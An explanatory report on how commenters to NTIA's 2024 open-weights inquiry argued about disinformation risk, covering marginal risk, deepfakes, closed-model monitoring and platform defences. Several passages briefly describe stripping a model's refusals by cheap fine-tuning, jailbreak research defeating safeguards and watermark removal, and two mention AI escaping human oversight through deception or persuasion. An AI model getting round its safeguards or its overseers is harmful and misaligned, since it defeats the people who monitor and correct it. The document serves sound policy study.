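# Disinformation risk in the comments on NTIA's 2024 open-weights inquiry

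## What the inquiry asked about disinformation

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, the public can download. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, asked for public comment on the benefits and risks of releasing the weights of powerful models. One risk it raised was disinformation, out of concern that people who wanted to deceive voters would find open models useful and that nobody would be monitoring their use. NTIA received more than three hundred comments from companies, trade associations, university researchers, advocacy groups and others. Not all of them mentioned disinformation, and those that did disagreed about it, partly because of how the White House and NTIA had framed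 the inquiry.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. The output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, a process that feeds it many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the developer's purpose. NTIA (2024) pointed out when it launched the inquiry that a person who already has the weights can skip this training.

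Some developers keep their models' weights private. Users reach such a closed model through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other software sends requests), so the developer can monitor use, refuse a request or cut off an account. Other developers publish the weights for download. *Background*, a chapter of the NTIA report that came out of the inquiry, describes what changes when they do.

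Anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Someone might fine-tune a model to teach it a neglected language, or to remove its safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and then share the altered copy. Closed models are also vulnerable, because users find wordings that get past the refusals and some developers offer fine-tuning through the API. But NTIA judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

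The holder can also run the model on a private machine, where the developer cannot see how it is used. This privacy helps a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, but it also hides a propagandist's use of the model from the developer.

A release is also permanent. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who have downloaded them keep their copies and can share them by other routes. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Even weights given only to selected people can leak and spread. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) recounts that the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests.

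Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, treats open and closed as the ends of a range and sets out seven levels of access between them. For disinformation, the most important step is the one that makes the weights downloadable, because after it the developer can no longer reliably monitor use or refuse requests. Size also matters. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a legal demand to take them down will work. Image generators were small, so they were less likely to run there.

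### Disinformation, influence operations and deepfakes

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent, such as the invented court cases lawyers have copied from a chatbot into their briefs. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert campaign to change what a target public believes or does. It often uses disinformation, but a network of fake accounts promoting true stories would also count.

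A political deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that falsely shows a political figure or event. In 2022 a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky urging Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms circulated online. In January 2024, a month before the inquiry opened, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The calls caused immediate alarm about the coming elections. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, another chapter of the report, covers both cases and traces the Biden voice to a proprietary voice-cloning model, not one with open weights.

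These harms also involve different kinds of model, which mattered a good deal for what the inquiry formally covered. Someone running an influence operation that needs thousands of posts would use a language model, while a forger would use an image, video or voice generator.

### What the executive order covered

President Biden ordered the inquiry on 30 October 2023, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and report to the president within 270 days, by late July 2024. In that section, Biden singled out the danger of "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model".

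The consultation concerned a legal category, the dual-use foundation model. Under section 3(k) of the order, a model belongs to it if developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels), if it has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and if it is useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Three examples follow:

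- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

None of the order's examples mentions disinformation. The third involves deception, but of a model's overseers, not voters. The order does not necessarily exclude disinformation, though, because the examples follow the words "such as by". A commenter could argue that a model unusually good at running influence operations posed a serious risk to national security and belonged in the category.

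Still, the order addresses disinformation elsewhere. Its opening section lists disinformation with fraud, discrimination and bias as a harm that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, and section 4.5 covers labelling synthetic content, detecting it and tracing its origin. A close reader of the Federal Register text could reasonably have concluded that the open-weights consultation was about weapons and hacking, and that other officials were dealing with deepfakes.

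The size requirement narrowed the definition further. "Tens of billions" is imprecise, but NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in the executive summary of its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). Most of the open models that could then make political deepfakes were smaller than that. When NTIA wrote, no open text-to-image model had more than 10 billion parameters. The largest version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, had about 3 billion, and an earlier version that could already produce realistic abusive images had 860 million. People had already made and spread political deepfakes with open models of this size.

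Several open language models exceeded 10 billion parameters, so an influence operation that wrote its posts with one of them could fall within the inquiry's formal scope. Somewhat strangely, a forger who used a small open model to put a candidate in a compromising picture fell outside it.

The order also required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold for training computation is easy to confuse with the one above, but it was not part of the definition of a dual-use model.

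A later order rescinded Biden's on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the definition in Biden's order was still in effect when people commented in 2024.

### The request for comment

NTIA announced the inquiry on 21 February 2024 and published the formal request five days later in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's journal of official notices. Comments were due by 27 March, thirty days after publication.

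Much of the request's background section describes the potential benefits of openness. NTIA wrote that open models could help small firms compete, let outside experts inspect the technology, and give people tools to resist authoritarian regimes. It also warned that the "lack of monitoring of open foundation models may worsen existing challenges", and gave two examples: making it easier to create synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, and "enabling mass disinformation campaigns".

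That is the request's only sentence on disinformation, and NTIA worded it carefully. NTIA attributed the danger to the loss of monitoring, treated the problem as an existing one, and claimed nothing stronger than "may". It cited two sources in a footnote.

Brammer's report lists targeted disinformation campaigns, particularly around elections, among the malicious uses of AI, and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens. Brammer based this conclusion on interviews, a survey and working-group meetings, and acknowledges relying in places on the group's collective judgement where research was missing. The conclusion is an informed opinion about a tendency, and the report does not measure disinformation.

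The other source was a *Washington Post* article from December 2023 about AI-written fake news. A George Washington University media notice, *Websites Containing AI-Generated Fake Articles Increased Over 1,000% Since May* (2023), quotes the article's main figure. NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation, had found 49 websites hosting false articles written by AI in May of that year and more than 600 by December. These totals cover AI-written sites in general, so they cannot show whether open models contributed to the rapid growth. NTIA therefore put the claim to the public with little evidence, which may be appropriate for a request for comment.

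The word "disinformation" does not appear in any of the request's nine numbered questions, most of which have several parts. Question 2(d) comes closest. In it, NTIA asked whether governments or anyone else could use open weights in "novel ways" that cause security risks or make existing ones worse, and listed infrastructure, public health, human and civil rights, democracy, defence and the economy among the things at risk. A comment about election deepfakes would most naturally fall under "democracy". The word "novel" fits less well, since propaganda is old and the usual fear is that AI makes more of it for less money.

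NTIA then asked how these risks compare with those of closed models (sub-question 2(d)(i)) and with those of other software and information resources (2(d)(ii)). To answer in full, a commenter would have to show that open models produce worse or more numerous lies than people could produce without open models, and not just that the lies are convincing.

Commenters could also raise disinformation under several other questions. NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and which the most likely (2(f)), whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation (5(d)), and whether sites that host models should reject those that fail safety standards (7(e)). It also asked whether the 10²⁶ figure was a useful measure of risk in the long term (8(b)), and whether it should look at models outside the dual-use definition (8(c)). Elsewhere in the Federal Register notice, it said it was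 interested in hearing about such models, so commenters could also discuss the small image generators.

NTIA never asked directly about disinformation, and commenters did not have to answer every question. If an organisation left disinformation out of a long submission on open weights, that is only weak evidence that it thought the risk was small. It may have had nothing to add, or it may have followed the order's examples and written about weapons.

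On 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported receiving 332 written comments, and it used the same figure in its July report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362, and neither organisation explains the difference. The Initiative, which promotes open-source software and submitted its own comment, summarised 31 of the submissions in a few lines each. None of those summaries mentions disinformation. This reflects the Initiative's selection more than the content of the submissions, because NTIA later cited two of the summarised groups, Access Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, for concerns about disinformation.

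### Marginal risk

The comparisons in question 2(d) are central to the idea of marginal risk, which recurs throughout the debate. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a review led from Stanford and Princeton, did much to popularize the term.

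Suppose someone wants a fake picture of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash, to post in the week before an election. A skilled person could make it in an afternoon with photo-editing software. A closed image generator could make it in a minute if the request got past the developer's filter, but the developer might notice and close the account. An open model would be just as fast, and no developer would be able to notice. The picture could do the same damage in all three cases. The marginal risk of the open model therefore covers only pictures that people could not have made, or could not have got away with making, using photo-editing software or a closed generator. If there are few of those, the marginal risk is small even when the pictures themselves are very harmful.

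NTIA adopted a stricter version of this approach for its report. It counted a risk only if open dual-use models posed more of it than closed ones, technology other than AI, or AI models too small to meet the definition. The risk also had to come from future releases, beyond any risk from weights already in circulation, since no policy can take those back. NTIA noted that this last condition matters mainly for proposals to restrict releases.

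Applied strictly, these conditions exclude small open image generators from the definition and make them part of the baseline for deepfake risk. The better those generators already are at faking a candidate, the less marginal risk a larger open model can add, so a serious existing problem makes the measured risk look smaller. NTIA did not apply the conditions this strictly, and said it was extrapolating from the smaller models when it discussed deepfakes.

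NTIA also added two cautions to the framework. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also conceded that, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, proof that a release was dangerous may come only after the release.

Commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right test. NTIA quotes endorsements from Meta and Microsoft, and from advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and Public Knowledge. Endorsing the test committed them to very little on disinformation. A commenter could use it to find a large marginal risk if they thought closed models' filters stop many propagandists and extra volume does harm in itself, or almost none if they thought the filters are unreliable and the hard part is getting people's attention.

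## The case that open weights add little disinformation risk

On 25 March 2024, two days before the comment period closed, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, organised the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Much of it concerns competition, research and civil rights, but the signatories used disinformation as their example when explaining how the government should weigh the risks of open models.

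They wrote that anyone who says open models make disinformation campaigns easier to run has to compare them with closed models, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, and with older tools, such as Photoshop. In a footnote, they quoted *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan: "the bottleneck for successful disinformation operations is not the cost of creating it".

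Between them, several commenters argued that people can already make deceptive content with closed models and older tools. They also argued that producing it was never propagandists' main obstacle, because reaching people and changing their minds is harder. On this view, defences work best where content spreads, and restricting weights would have major downsides and prevent little disinformation.

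The signatories were a mixed group. EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that trains and releases open language models, had an obvious interest in the outcome. The interest was less obvious for Accountable Tech, which campaigns for tougher rules on large technology companies, and for the National Fair Housing Alliance. The signatories could agree partly because they asked for little. They wanted evidence of marginal risk and did not claim to know what it would show. They also wrote "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial", and accepted that openness may make AI risks worse in some situations. They gave no example, so it is unclear whether they had disinformation in mind.

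Mozilla, EleutherAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also filed their own comments. The Open Source Initiative's summaries leave out disinformation, so readers can't tell from them what the three thought about it.

### Closed models and older tools

Withholding model weights would achieve little if propagandists could use other means instead. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that skilled Photoshop users have long been able to make almost anything look real. For written propaganda, the equivalent is a staff of paid writers, and state operations in China and Russia were mass-producing posts before they had language models.

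Closed models are a less certain substitute, because their developers try to block misuse. Meta, which released Llama 2's weights in 2023, told NTIA that a closed approach is not necessarily safer. Safeguards on an API can fail, insiders can steal weights, and companies can release them by accident.

Meta cited research by Andy Zou and colleagues on ways of defeating a model's refusals. In its comment, CDT (2024) counts the same research as a benefit of openness, because researchers could find attacks using Vicuna, an open model built from Llama, and then try them on the closed GPT-4. This complicates Meta's evidence, since without open weights the closed substitutes might have been somewhat harder to misuse.

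The fake Biden robocalls are a clearer example because the forger used a proprietary model and didn't need open weights. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and a closed provider can at least monitor for abuse, which is the other side's main reply.

### The distribution bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create, and thought it might help propagandists sound more familiar with a foreign culture. But they wrote that getting false content into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not reduce that distribution cost.

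Suppose an influence operation spends $10,000 of its $100,000 budget on words and pictures, and the rest on building accounts, gaining followers and avoiding moderators. Free content would save it a tenth of its budget. Switching from a closed model to an open one would save only part of that tenth, since the closed model is cheap too. These figures are invented, and Kapoor and Narayanan gave none, but this reasoning makes the marginal risk look small.

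Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a hoax from May 2023, when a Twitter account posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hoaxer hardly needed AI. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked, or a fake that a digital artist could make in ten minutes. The hoax spread because the account had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it.

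This example supports half of the claim, that a bad picture can do damage if the right accounts share it. It does not show that distribution is expensive, because the check mark was cheap and easy to get, as the paper itself complains. When a platform makes verification this easy, distribution costs fall and the cost of content becomes a larger share of the total.

Even posts that reach people may not persuade them. Kapoor and Narayanan cited research that detected no meaningful effect of Russian social media accounts on attitudes, polarization or voting in the 2016 US election. If persuasion is that difficult, producing more posts may achieve little.

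The weakest premise is that AI does not make disinformation easier to distribute. A language model can help with distribution by writing a thousand different versions of a post or by keeping a fake account chatting plausibly for months. Kapoor and Narayanan considered a similar use of AI in phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. They thought varied wording would make such messages only slightly harder to catch, if at all, because filters also examine the sender and other metadata. That argument is reasonable for email, but they did not work out whether it holds for networks of fake social media accounts.

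They also excluded voice cloning for scams from the argument, writing that good voice clones were a new capability and that a scam can do harm without reaching many people. They were thinking of fraud, but seven months later the Biden robocalls reached voters by telephone, where social media moderators could do nothing about them.

### What the research review found

The letter's signatories took the idea of marginal risk from the review by Kapoor and colleagues, which covered published research on seven kinds of misuse: disinformation, spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), cyberattacks, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The reviewers picked one study of each and checked it against six steps they thought a full analysis needs. For disinformation, they picked Micah Musser's 2023 cost analysis of language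 models and influence operations.

| Step | What the analyst has to do | Result for Musser's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Say who would misuse the model and how | Complete: propagandists making cheap content for influence operations |
| Existing risk | Describe the harm without open models | Partial: examples of mass-produced posts, but no analysis of their effect on society |
| Existing defences | Describe how society already copes | Missing: some reference to platforms' and developers' efforts, but nothing on how well they work |
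| Marginal risk | Show what open models add | Missing: evidence of cheaper content, but not of demand for it, its real-world effect or the cost of distributing it |
| Ease of defence | Consider how defenders could respond | Partial: the cost of avoiding monitoring on closed and open models, but not what platforms could do |
| Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Complete |

Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed every step. On 27 March, 21 researchers, several of whom had co-written the review, reported this result to NTIA in a comment published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The group, which included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, wrote in a personal capacity. They said the studies in six of the seven areas, including disinformation, "do not provide persuasive evidence" of marginal risk.

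That finding is about the studies and does not show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues warned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily a flawed one. The study they chose on intimate images was among the six that fell short, but when they worked through the steps themselves, they found a considerable marginal risk, because people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person. They did the same for automated searches for software flaws and found a low marginal risk. They made no such assessment of disinformation, so its marginal risk could be high or low.

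The claim that distribution is the bottleneck also influenced how Kapoor and colleagues scored Musser. They marked the study down for leaving out distribution costs, such as maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation, which they thought likely to outweigh the cost of producing content. They may well be right, but they gave no figures.

The letter, the essay, the review and the Stanford HAI comment should not count as four independent opinions, because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are named on all four. The review's 25 authors also included eight of the letter's 24 academic signatories and Kevin Bankston of CDT, one of the letter's two contacts. Other review authors worked for EleutherAI, Meta and Mozilla AI. These groups do agree, but much of their agreement comes from one shared analysis.

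The review includes one historical case that supports this side. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in stages between February and November, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation, and it found no evidence of misuse in that time. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote far worse than the models of 2024, and OpenAI had no reliable way to see what people did with the weights.

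### Meta's comment

Meta both developed Llama and owned Facebook and Instagram, where influence operations look for an audience. Its 48-page comment does not contain the words "disinformation" or "deepfake." "Misinformation" appears twice, once in a list of the specialists who tested Llama 2 and once in a passage about researchers tricking an older chatbot into remembering false claims.

Question 2(d) mentioned democracy, which gave Meta an obvious chance to discuss disinformation. Meta answered that malicious actors "will use any technology they can to advance their objectives" and that it expected them to use both open and closed models. It then wrote about network intrusions and stolen databases. When NTIA asked which risks were the most severe, Meta replied that the most severe would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them.

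Meta came closest to the bottleneck argument in a passage on phishing. It said that language models could write sophisticated phishing emails at scale, but that the harm happens only when somebody receives the email and acts on it. Attackers do not need a language model to write one. The best defences therefore lie elsewhere, such as in multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is not enough.

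Someone could make the same argument about propaganda, although Meta did not. The comparison is imperfect, because there is no second check when a voter believes a false story. Meta could have offered better evidence from its own platforms, but it gave NTIA no figures on how often influence operations used AI or how many people they reached before moderators removed them.

Meta's own decisions fit this argument less well, because it judged that the risks of voice generation justified limiting access to a model. It published only a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, and gave a small group of researchers access to the model. Meta explained that such tools "can raise concerns about voice impersonation or other abuses" and needed more safety work.

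Meta also told NTIA that determined, well-resourced and capable actors could overcome every method it knew of for regaining control of released weights. Its Llama 2 licence forbids users from intentionally deceiving or misleading others, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

### Defences downstream and the cost of restricting weights

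Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, acknowledged in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. It named intentional disinformation from language models and misleading deepfakes from audiovisual ones.

Stability AI argued that several layers of defence can reduce the risk. Developers can remove unsafe material from the training data and fine-tune the model to behave better. Companies that host a model can filter requests and outputs. The law can punish users for fraud, defamation or election interference, and social media platforms can limit what spreads.

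Many of these safeguards do not constrain a forger who runs the model at home. CDT conceded that malicious actors have a reason to keep using an old version of an open model if a newer one suppresses what they want to do. By default, Stability AI's open software also included code that adds an invisible watermark to each image, but Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their essay that bad actors can simply remove this feature from Stable Diffusion.

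Stability AI wrote that platforms play an "outsized role" in spreading harmful content, whether or not it was made with AI. It suggested that platforms could review photorealistic images from new or unverified accounts by default, unless trusted metadata confirmed the images' origin. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted platforms to share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that once one company had identified a fake, the others could recognise it. Both measures would work equally well on fakes from open models, closed models and Photoshop, which is an advantage over controlling weights.

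Defenses against disinformation also depend on platforms' willingness to carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that YouTube, Instagram and other platforms had rolled back protections against misinformation ahead of the 2024 election. They also acknowledged that their approach could leave fact-checkers, journalists and platforms paying to deal with problems created by AI companies.

Restricting weights also has drawbacks. The joint letter's signatories warned that broad export controls could hold back research, limit safety testing that relies on open models, and hurt small firms most. They also thought courts might find that such controls violate the First Amendment, as courts had found with limits on publishing encryption code. Stability AI counted 4,560 outside developers who had published variants of Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face by February 2024. Restrictions would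 also hinder some defensive work. Meta pointed out that University of Maryland researchers had used one of its open language models to develop watermarks for AI-written text.

The benefits of restricting open weights would be uncertain, partly because an American rule would not stop developers abroad. Meta listed capable open models from the United Arab Emirates and China, and a propagandist could download one of those instead. Stability AI opposed making developers seek approval before release, even though it called election disinformation one of the "most immediate and tangible" risks of generative AI. It observed that Photoshop, Word and WhatsApp had all contributed to deepfakes, fake news or phishing, and that governments did not regulate the technology inside them.

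The remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof. The Stanford HAI comment agreed that concern about misuse was warranted, but called for substantial evidence before the government imposed requirements on developers. Such evidence is hard to collect when nobody monitors use, but the comment asked the government to fund studies of marginal risk and to consider requiring companies to disclose more.

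## The case that open weights make disinformation worse

Access Now, a digital rights group, told NTIA that malicious people can obtain open models, "remove built-in safety features, and potentially misuse them for malicious purposes". Its first example was disinformation. NTIA quoted the sentence in its July 2024 report. Access Now described what these people could do and named no campaign there, but it made the central point that the developer cannot stop people who already have the weights.

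The rest of the case comes from the privacy group EPIC, safety and security commenters who were mostly concerned with other dangers, and propaganda research that NTIA cited.

### Removable safeguards

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, explained in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) why training an open model to refuse requests protects it so poorly. Current methods largely leave the model able to produce what it has learned to refuse, so anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training.

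The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) reported in *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that MIT researchers spent $200 on computing to fine-tune a large Llama 2 model. The fine-tuned model would answer virology questions from someone who said they were planning to release a bioweapon.

Removing a model's refusals probably helps a propagandist less than it helps someone who wants a weapon. A request for a dangerous virus is easy to recognise, but a closed model would probably write 200 angry words about a rise in bus fares, because that request looks like ordinary politics. Safeguards matter more when the request is obviously deceptive, such as one for a photorealistic picture of a named candidate taking a bribe.

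### Use that no provider can see

For written propaganda, losing the ability to monitor users may matter more than losing refusals. Suppose a customer asks for 5,000 posts about bus fares, each in the voice of a different local resident. Any one of the posts could pass as genuine, but the provider of a closed model can see that they were all requested by the same account and ban the customer. If the customer runs an open model instead, the developer can't see the requests or cut off access.

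The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that worries mainly about humans losing control of AI smarter than they are. In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC*, MIRI (2024) wrote that a closed provider can monitor users' requests, the model's outputs and any fine-tuning. It suggested that other AI systems could do this monitoring to protect users' privacy. None of this is feasible once people can host the model themselves.

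The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) wrote in *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* that open release also makes it harder to identify the people responsible for misuse. This matters for influence operations because they are usually covert. A provider's account records might help investigators work out who was behind a campaign, but the developer has no such records when a propagandist runs the model on their own computer.

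How much protection the public loses when weights are open depends on how well closed providers monitor their customers. MIRI conceded that attackers may find ways around a closed model's safeguards more easily than its owner can block them. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group called monitoring only a potential benefit of closed models, with many practical challenges still to overcome. A propagandist banned by one provider can also try another.

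### Cheaper campaigns, and more people running them

MIRI wrote that AI systems could automate misinformation campaigns and make them significantly cheaper by reducing the work people have to do. NTIA cited Josh Goldstein and colleagues, who expected generative models to make influence operations better, cheaper and larger, and to "widen the aperture for political actors who consider waging these campaigns".

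That last prediction is a fairly good answer to the argument that distribution is the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that content accounts for little of a propagandist's costs. That is plausible for an operation that has to build an audience from nothing, but less so for someone who already has one. For example, the administrator of a small town's Facebook group with 3,000 members might want to sink a candidate for mayor. The administrator can already reach voters for free. Inventing a steady supply of believable stories, pictures and recordings used to take time and skill, which might have deterred the administrator, but a model can now do much of that work.

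But these predictions concern generative AI in general. Closed chatbots also produce text at low cost, and beginners may find them easier to use than downloaded models. Open weights lower the barrier further mainly for people whom closed providers would refuse, ban or overcharge. Withers also noted that running and fine-tuning the largest models is impractical on consumer hardware, so an amateur at home would have to use a smaller and probably weaker model.

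Organised groups have more to gain from open weights. Withers expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years if spending kept growing at the same rate. Releasing a model's weights gives a head start to anyone who cannot or will not pay for training, including foreign governments. A propaganda agency could use the weights to run a capable model that no American company can switch off.

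### Content tailored to an audience

Clumsy phrasing or a wrong local detail can expose a foreign influence operation. NTIA cited researchers' concern that language models would help foreign actors write targeted disinformation with more cultural and linguistic sophistication. Writing about malicious use in general, MIRI said that a model can adapt its presentation to a particular user in a way that a search engine cannot.

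Closed models can do this too, but open weights also let users fine-tune a model for any purpose. The best illustrations in the submissions come from biology. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on the open-access papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. They reported that the resulting model, BioMistral, outperformed existing open medical models.

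The Center's second example involved Evo, an open model for designing DNA and proteins. Its developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes people, animals and plants) from the training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability "is far from final".

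The same would presumably hold for political writing. If a model handles a minority language or regional dialect badly, a propagandist could train it on new examples as easily as a local newspaper could. Withers warned that rival states might own unpublished datasets they could use to fine-tune leading models in threatening ways, and wanted the US government to check for this regularly. Withers was thinking of hacking, but a state with a large archive of another country's private messages might have a similar advantage in propaganda.

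The marginal risk from open weights is probably small in English, which closed models already wrote fluently, and larger in languages they handled poorly. It is probably also larger for material so plainly deceptive that no provider would knowingly help a customer train a model to produce it.

### EPIC on deepfakes and training data

NTIA stated that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes by letting malicious actors make convincing political deepfakes. In support, it cited two pages of a comment from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. NTIA did not quote those pages, so its report does not show how EPIC argued the point or whether EPIC compared open generators with closed ones.

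EPIC was also concerned that false content would outlast the campaign that produced it. NTIA attributed this to "one commenter", and its footnote gives EPIC's comment number and a 2023 EPIC report on generative AI. Roughly, the argument is that a campaign posts a false story in thousands of slightly different versions, and developers collect it with other web text to train their next models. Those models then repeat the story to people who ask about the subject. Some of those people post the answers online, where developers may collect them again, by which time the campaign's own accounts may have been gone for years.

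EPIC gave some support for two steps in this process in a later filing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). EPIC wrote that the most popular AI applications rely on data that companies scrape indiscriminately from the web, and that a trained model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned. EPIC was writing about personal data, but both points apply equally to false stories.

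The concern is plausible but only indirectly connected to open weights. Lies from a closed model or a paid human writer enter the training data the same way, so open models make the problem worse only if they add substantially to the total. Developers can also filter what they collect. NTIA gave no estimate of how often models pick up disinformation like this.

### Support for openness from the same groups

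Neither EPIC nor Access Now simply opposed open models. The Open Source Initiative reports that EPIC thought open weights might encourage more independent evaluation of AI systems and more competition than closed weights would. EPIC asked NTIA to consider the advantages and disadvantages of every degree of openness. The Initiative also reports that Access Now wanted NTIA to examine how AI was consolidating the power of large technology companies and how models affect marginalised communities. The Initiative had reason to highlight these points, but they are consistent with what NTIA cites, because a group can fear that propagandists will misuse open models and also object to a few companies controlling all the others.

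The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Fair Housing Alliance filed a joint ten-page comment, the ACLU's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It contains nothing about disinformation, deepfakes or elections, which is a little surprising, since the ACLU and the Leadership Conference both campaign on voting rights.

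The four groups wrote about algorithms that already affect people's chances of getting a home, a job, a loan or medical care. They valued openness because it lets outside auditors and journalists look for discrimination, and because it might weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. They also insisted that a developer should not escape regulation by calling a system open. An employer who screens job applicants with an open model, for example, should have to audit it as if it were closed. The coalition did not extend that principle to election deepfakes, although it could have.

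### What safety and security commenters worried about

Withers set out the arguments about safeguards, monitoring and irreversible release as clearly as anyone, but applied them to cyber operations and competition with China. Withers noted that US export controls limit Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, and that open weights let those labs download models they might be unable to train themselves. The excerpts of Withers's response that CNAS published do not mention disinformation.

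According to the Open Source Initiative, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked the government to establish risk categories and thresholds, with precautions that depend on how a model performs in evaluations. The group was also concerned that overly strict rules would concentrate the market. In its chapter on societal risks, NTIA cited The Future Society on pornography made with offshoots of Stable Diffusion, but not on propaganda.

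MIRI listed "misinformation or persuasion campaigns" among the main ways malicious people could use current AI to cause catastrophic or society-wide harm. But it ranked weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as the top near-term risks, and loss of human control over later systems as the top longer-term risk. It mentioned persuasion again as a skill an AI system might use to escape its developers' control. MIRI had said at the start that it would generally leave risks outside its expertise to others.

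The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NTIA to prioritize models that could help someone start a pandemic. It argued that officials had little time before the executive order's deadlines, so they should at least address the most catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It is unclear from the published summary whether a model exceptionally good at propaganda would count as high-risk.

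The AI Policy and Governance Working Group listed "information integrity" among the known risks of open models, between bias and child sexual abuse material, but did not develop the point there. It also noted that Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computation to train than many prominent language models, and warned against overlooking its risks for that reason. This matters for deepfakes because a rule based only on computing power would miss the image generators that forgers were using. Even so, the group wanted a "policy bias towards openness", with short delays and testing in proportion to the risk.

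These commenters therefore supplied much of the reasoning behind the claim that open weights make disinformation worse, without making disinformation their priority. They may have judged that propaganda does less harm than a pandemic, or they may have been following the executive order's examples.

### What the case has to show

Evidence that people can misuse open models is not enough to meet the marginal-risk test. Anyone making the disinformation case would also have to identify propagandists whom closed providers refuse, detect or deter, and show that they do noticeably better with an open model than with Photoshop, hired writers or weights already in circulation. The final step would be to show that the extra content deceives people or overwhelms the platforms' moderators.

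None of the safety and security arguments described above does this for disinformation. MIRI did part of it by comparing AI with search engines, and open models with monitored ones, but it offered no evidence about an actual or experimental propaganda campaign. Withers compared the controls on open and closed models in detail and said that claims about risks and benefits should be tested empirically where possible. The passages that NTIA cited from Access Now and EPIC may have had more support, but NTIA reported no measurements from either group.

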